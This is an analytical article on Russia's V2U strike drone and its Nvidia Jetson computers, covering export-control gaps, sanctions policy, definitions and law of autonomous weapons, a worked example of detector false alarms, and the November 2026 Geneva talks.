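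Second-hand sales could explain the modules in a few missiles, but they are a poor explanation for those in the V2U. Russia was using the drone 30 to 50 times a day, if Beskrestnov's estimate is right, and a factory needs a steady supply of identical modules. TechSpot reports that investigators dated the module in the S-71M missile to March 2025, so it was at most 17 months old when the GUR announced the find. That leaves little time for a first owner to use it and resell it.

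Nvidia could still help to trace the modules, because it should have a record of the first sale even if it cannot follow later ones. If the GUR can read a serial number on a recovered Jetson, Nvidia or its distributor could look up the first buyer, and investigators could start there. Nvidia did not respond when Yle asked how it keeps its products from reaching Russia.

### The law on a small computer

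American export law covers American goods anywhere in the world and many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. A trader in Shenzhen therefore needs an American licence to send a Jetson to Russia, and US policy since the invasion has been to refuse one. But other governments don't have to enforce American law, and the Indian server exports were legal under India's own rules.

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan also share a list of about 50 customs categories that matter most to Russia's weapons industry, with processors and memory chips in the top tier. Exporters, banks and customs officers can use the list to identify shipments that deserve attention, although a finished computer falls under a different customs code from a bare processor.

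The EU bans exports of such goods to Russia. Its eleventh sanctions package, in June 2023, focused on preventing circumvention, according to *Sanctions and Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* from the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland. Since March 2024, EU exporters of the most sensitive goods have had to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries. This helps when goods leave from Europe, but not when a Jetson goes from an Asian factory to a Chinese distributor.

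A Jetson Orin is close to an ordinary commercial product outside Russia and a few other embargoed countries. The strictest American chip controls apply to large data-centre chips. Rules from October 2023 use a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China. Nvidia advertised the type of Jetson in the S-71M at 100 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 800, compared with about 16,000 for an H100 data-centre chip.

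A distributor can generally send Jetson modules to China without a licence, unless it knows of a forbidden military use. Otherwise, someone breaks the law only by sending them on to Russia, and by then the modules are far from any American inspector.

Proposals to track chips don't fill this gap. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. As introduced, it applies to products under the advanced-chip controls, which don't include the Jetson Orin. Extending it to a module that costs a few hundred dollars would be difficult. One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a trusted server, since the delay sets a maximum distance between them. That suits an expensive chip that spends years in a data centre with an internet connection, but a drone's computer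 can work offline from the day the factory installs it.

### What the controls have achieved

New Western parts keep reaching Russian drones. In Euromaidan Press' *German, Japanese, Swiss, American, Taiwanese, British — all 2025-made parts found*, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's presidential commissioner for sanctions policy, described components made in 2025 in drones that had just struck Ukrainian cities. Sanctions have at least forced buyers to keep changing supply routes. In *Russian drone update*, Kiyan and Bacic used trade records to follow one company in Russia's drone supply chain and found that it kept getting American and European technology from a changing series of Asian suppliers.

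Russia needs only a small supply of Jetsons for the V2U. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts the price of the drone's Jetson at $249. At 900 to 1,500 drones a month, Russia would need $2.7 million to $4.5 million worth a year, compared with an average of about $23 million a year for all Nvidia products, based on Yle's figure. If middlemen charged three times the normal price, each drone would cost about $500 more, which is unlikely to make an army give up a weapon that can destroy a howitzer.

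Militarnyi's *New Components and Foreign Parts Manufactured in 2025 Discovered in Shahed Drones* nevertheless reports Vlasiuk's preliminary estimate that sanctions on drone electronics cost Russia at least $7 billion in one year. That figure is hard to assess without knowing how he calculated it, and his job is to argue for more sanctions. Official trade data can also be misleading. TechSpot reports that Russian customs recorded a 95 percent fall in imports of Intel processors in 2024, yet the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought over 120,000 processors that year, about 30 percent more than the year before.

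There are better reasons to think that export controls cause Russia some trouble. A manufacturer with normal access to Nvidia's distributors would have little reason to put developer kits in a production weapon, so the kits in the V2U and MS001 may mean that Russia buys whatever it can find. They may also date from an early stage of development. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) concludes that sanctions have disrupted some supply channels but redirected procurement to countries outside the coalition that enforces them. The V2U shows no sign of a serious shortage, since even the drones without modems had powerful computers.

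### Which measures could help

IISS recommends stronger end-use controls, more accountability for distributors and better checks by industry. Distributors are a sensible place to start because they are fewer than the shops and traders further down the chain, and they depend on Nvidia for their stock. They could require bulk buyers to identify their own customers, and refuse new companies that order hundreds of modules without an obvious product to put them in. Nvidia could make these checks a condition of supply without a new law. The checks would miss people who buy a few kits at a time, but collecting a thousand modules a month that way would be slow and conspicuous.

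Sanctions on individual resellers work less well. Yle's records include about 300 companies that sold Nvidia products to Russia. Nearly 80 have appeared on American or EU sanctions lists, but most of the 300 made only one sale, so by the time a government lists such a company, its owners may no longer need it. Prosecution is a stronger threat to people who live where the law applies. According to an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, reported by RBC-Ukraine, Chinese middlemen who were short of data-centre chips for Russia urgently tried to order from an American company, which refused because it feared criminal charges.

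China is the hardest part of the problem. *Chinese Firms Keep Drone Parts Flowing to Russia and Iran Despite Sanctions* (Khomenko), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, reports that small Chinese companies openly sell engines, batteries and microchips for these drones. A small firm with no American business has little to fear from American sanctions, but its bank has more to lose. In December 2023 Washington threatened to sanction foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry, and many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments. Leetop is also more exposed than a shell company, since its carrier boards are useless without Nvidia's modules. But cutting off its supply would be hard to justify without evidence that it knowingly supplied Russia or ignored obvious warnings.

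Technical locks would be easy to get around. If Nvidia required every Jetson to contact its servers before first use, a middleman could activate the modules in China and then ship them. Repeated checks would catch more of them, but would also disable farm machines and robots that work without an internet connection. A lock that disabled modules in the war zone would need location data, and the V2U can probably fly without satellite navigation. Such a lock could also disable the Jetsons in drones that Western companies build for Ukraine.

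Even a complete cut-off would leave Russia with substitutes. In July 2025 the GUR described another new Russian drone, a reconnaissance and decoy model made entirely of Chinese components. That drone had a simpler job than the V2U, but Chinese companies also make small processors that can run object detectors. Russian developers would have to adapt their software to a different chip and retest it, and the drones might recognise targets less reliably in the meantime.

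## What does the case show about rules for autonomous weapons?

Export controls probably can't keep small computers out of Russian drones, so the remaining question is how armies may use such drones. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 a conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding one. But the ordinary laws of war cover the V2U like any other weapon. They probably allow a crew to send one after howitzers in an area without civilians, even if software picks the howitzer, but probably forbid sending one to hunt for trucks on a road full of civilian traffic.

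### How the Red Cross and the Pentagon define an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person activates such a weapon, its sensors trigger the strike when something matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The definition doesn't require AI, so it includes landmines, which go off when someone steps on them. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves or only lock on to a target that a person has already chosen.

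The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 uses nearly the same test. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. The directive separately covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

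Whether a V2U with a working radio link is autonomous under the two definitions depends on the operator's role. If a pilot picks the target or has to approve one that software proposes, the drone isn't autonomous under either. If it attacks unless the operator stops it, it is autonomous under both, even though a person is watching. Without a link, a V2U that flies to a building whose coordinates the crew loaded isn't autonomous under either definition, but one that searches for vehicles and picks one is autonomous under both. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses the V2U as an example of the Pentagon's autonomous category, based on what Ukrainian intelligence reported.

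The definitions conflict when the crew chooses a group of vehicles before launch. Suppose a Russian reconnaissance drone spots a column of tanks, and a crew sends a V2U without a modem to hit any tank in it. Under the American directive, the column could count as a specific target group, making the drone semi-autonomous. The ICRC would probably call it autonomous, because the crew doesn't know which tank it will hit and the software finds one by matching a profile. Just Security discusses a similar case, in which a tank formation breaks up during the 20 minutes a drone swarm takes to reach it. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then attack the tanks one by one. The targets would have even longer to scatter during a long V2U flight.

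The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban them. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US has no rule requiring a human in the loop, although people often cite one. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has officially defined how much judgment that is, and American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount depends on the circumstances. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

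### What a launch crew has to know

The laws of war prohibit attacks on civilians and civilian objects. An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Some objects, such as warships and military radars, are military by nature, while others become military through the way an army uses them. A howitzer will still be a lawful target when the V2U arrives. A delivery van becomes a lawful target when soldiers load it with ammunition and may stop being one when they hand it back. A picture of the van from above usually won't show whether it is a lawful target.

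Since nobody intervenes after launch, the ICRC argues that the people using such a weapon must make every legal judgment beforehand. They must be satisfied that any strike the drone could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the search area and at any time during the flight. This test is much stricter than asking whether the drone usually hits soldiers. The ICRC's reading is not settled law. Lawyers disagree even about whether an attack with such a weapon begins when the crew launches it or when the software picks a target.

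The rule of proportionality also forbids the crew to attack if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. A V2U's warhead may hurt nobody but the gun crew if it hits a howitzer in a field, but it could kill shoppers if it hits an army truck beside a market. An object detector may give a truck much the same label and score in either place. Developers could program the drone to keep away from anything it recognises as a crowd, but its camera would miss people inside a building. In practice, the crew can judge proportionality in advance only if it confines the drone to places where any strike the drone might make would be acceptable.

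Commanders must also take feasible precautions, which include checking the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Nobody can call off a V2U that has no modem once it is launched. That alone doesn't make it illegal, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell lands within a minute or two on a point that the gunners chose, whereas a V2U can fly for an hour and find its own target. Russia has also built V2Us with modems, so a commander who sends one without a modem over a town should be able to explain why a version with a link wasn't feasible, and heavy jamming might be a good explanation.

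If the drone kills civilians, Russia as a state is responsible for what its armed forces do with it, but convicting a person is harder. A commander who knowingly orders an attack on a market commits a war crime, but one who sends a drone to look for army trucks, believing that the detector works, may have made an error that no court would punish. Prosecutors would need evidence, most of it held by Russia, of what the commander knew about the drone's mistakes, who put each kind of object on the target list, and which area the crew told it to search.

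### How a good detector picks bad targets

A calculation with invented figures shows why the search area matters so much. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. The detector flags 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones, which makes 18 military and 49 civilian candidates. Only the 18 are lawful targets. If the drone dives at one of the 67 candidates at random, it will hit a civilian vehicle almost three times out of four, even though the detector classified about 95 percent of all the vehicles correctly.

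Now suppose the crew confines the drone to a stretch of road near the front, where it meets the same 20 military vehicles but only 80 civilian ones. The same detector flags 18 military vehicles and 4 civilian ones, so about 82 percent of the candidates are lawful targets. To get that result in the original area, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.4 percent.

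A smaller area doesn't help if it has the same mix of traffic. If the crew searched a tenth of the original area, with 2 military and 98 civilian vehicles, the share of lawful targets would still average about 27 percent. The crew has to know where there are no civilians, which takes recent reconnaissance that gets older throughout the flight.

Nobody has published real error rates for the V2U, and the law doesn't set an acceptable rate. Human pilots also misidentify vehicles on blurred video, so a fair comparison would need their error rate too. The example favors the drone by assuming that a vehicle's appearance shows whether it is military. But soldiers also use civilian cars, and a detector trained to flag those will also flag similar cars driven by civilians.

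### Ukraine wants such drones too

The military argument for letting software choose targets is strongest where jamming is heaviest. Terminal guidance helps only once a pilot has seen the target, and jammers may cut the video long before that. A drone that finds its own target can attack a howitzer far behind the front without any link to a pilot, and one crew could launch many of them without a pilot for each.

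Ukraine has the same problem as Russia and has tried some of the same solutions. In Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, drones could adjust their flight after losing their signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, according to Just Security. Operators still selected the final targets on their screens. The Ukrainian manufacturer's reported test near Bakhmut went further, because the quadcopters were instructed to destroy everything they met. They complied with the law only to the extent that whoever launched them had chosen an area without civilians. Even there, they could have killed soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects.

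Despite these advantages, armies don't have to give software the final choice. Fibre-optic cables and mesh relays can keep a person in control despite jamming. An army can also restrict autonomous drones to targets that are military by nature. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters. Civilians use trucks but not air-defence radars, so a mistake is less likely than with a drone that looks for trucks.

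### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts drafted a text to ban autonomous weapons that armies cannot use lawfully and limit the targets, duration and area of use of the rest. The United States and Russia had heavily weakened the text by the time the group adopted its report in September 2026, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

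The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Fifty states, including France and Germany, had asked for an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and report a draft treaty text that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which cites The Guardian. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules, according to the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

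The talks ran through Friday night, and Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, says the majority kept softening its proposal to win over Russia and the United States. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and they were gone by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target date of 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They didn't settle whether the instrument will be binding, and Russia or the United States can block it because states must again agree by consensus.

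Few states have voted against further talks on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution calling for such talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Ukraine was among those that abstained. In 2025 the United States also voted against a similar resolution.

China has said it favours a ban on some autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper for the CCW it described the unacceptable ones very narrowly. They would be lethal, free of human control throughout the mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their own abilities in use. A V2U without a modem might have the first three features, and in a town perhaps the fourth. There is no sign that it learns during a flight, so a ban limited to weapons with all five features would probably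 leave it legal.

### A ban, limits or existing law

Supporters of a total ban argue that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, and that a simple rule is harder to bend than a complicated one. The ICRC wants a partial ban that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict. Bondar reports that the V2U can recognise human activity. If its software treats people as targets, the drone would fall under the ICRC's ban even on a battlefield with no civilians.

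The ICRC compares its proposal with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies used such weapons widely. Russia is already using the V2U in combat, so landmines are a closer precedent. Armies had used landmines for decades before states first restricted them and then banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. But Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and Ukraine has moved to suspend its obligations under it during the war.

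For autonomous weapons that attack only objects, the ICRC proposes limits on the type of target, the search area and the length of the mission. It would also confine them to places without civilians and require that a person be able to supervise them and intervene. A V2U without a modem that hunted howitzers in an evacuated area would still fail the supervision requirement, because no one could intervene. Armies that met this requirement would lose the ability to attack without a communications link, which makes these drones attractive under jamming. That loss helps to explain why states that make the drones resist such rules.

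Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with existing law. There is a good argument for this. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, and a commander who sends a drone to attack whatever it finds in a busy town already breaks them. A new treaty would also do little to restrain a government that ignores the old ones. But the ICRC pointed out in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General that states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons. A Russian officer could claim that a detector with a 5 percent false alarm rate is a reasonable precaution, and no treaty provision clearly rules that out.

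The V2U case suggests that limits on use are more promising than the alternatives. In the worked example, the danger comes mostly from where the drone searches and what it looks for, and a treaty could regulate both while still allowing it to hunt howitzers. Such limits would at least give lawyers and commanders a more definite standard than "feasible".

### Who could tell if a state cheated?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify because the forbidden part is mostly software. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range. But if they examined a V2U whose program waits for an operator's approval, a crew could still load a different program the next day. Some Western drones are similarly flexible. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius, an American drone, can carry out a whole mission by itself, though Anduril said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack.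 An army could drop that requirement without changing the airframe.

Wreckage provides limited evidence of whether a drone chose its own target. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without needing a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this, and outsiders still can't tell who is right. The presence or absence of a modem in a V2U doesn't settle the question either. Investigators may be able to learn what a drone's detector recognises from recovered code, as Ukrainian officials say they did after the Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia, but Russia can encrypt the code, and a drone that detonates as intended may destroy it.

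Negotiators could base rules on things that investigators can see. For example, they could require every drone that searches for targets to carry a radio for calling off the attack. Investigators who found wreckage without an antenna could then demand an explanation, though Russia could answer that the drone was flying to fixed coordinates rather than searching for targets. The rules could also require states to record the search area and target list for each mission, but the army under suspicion would hold those records.

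Investigators don't always need to know who or what chose the target. If V2Us repeatedly hit parcel vans and market stalls in places with no soldiers, the commanders who keep launching them can no longer plausibly claim they didn't expect such strikes.
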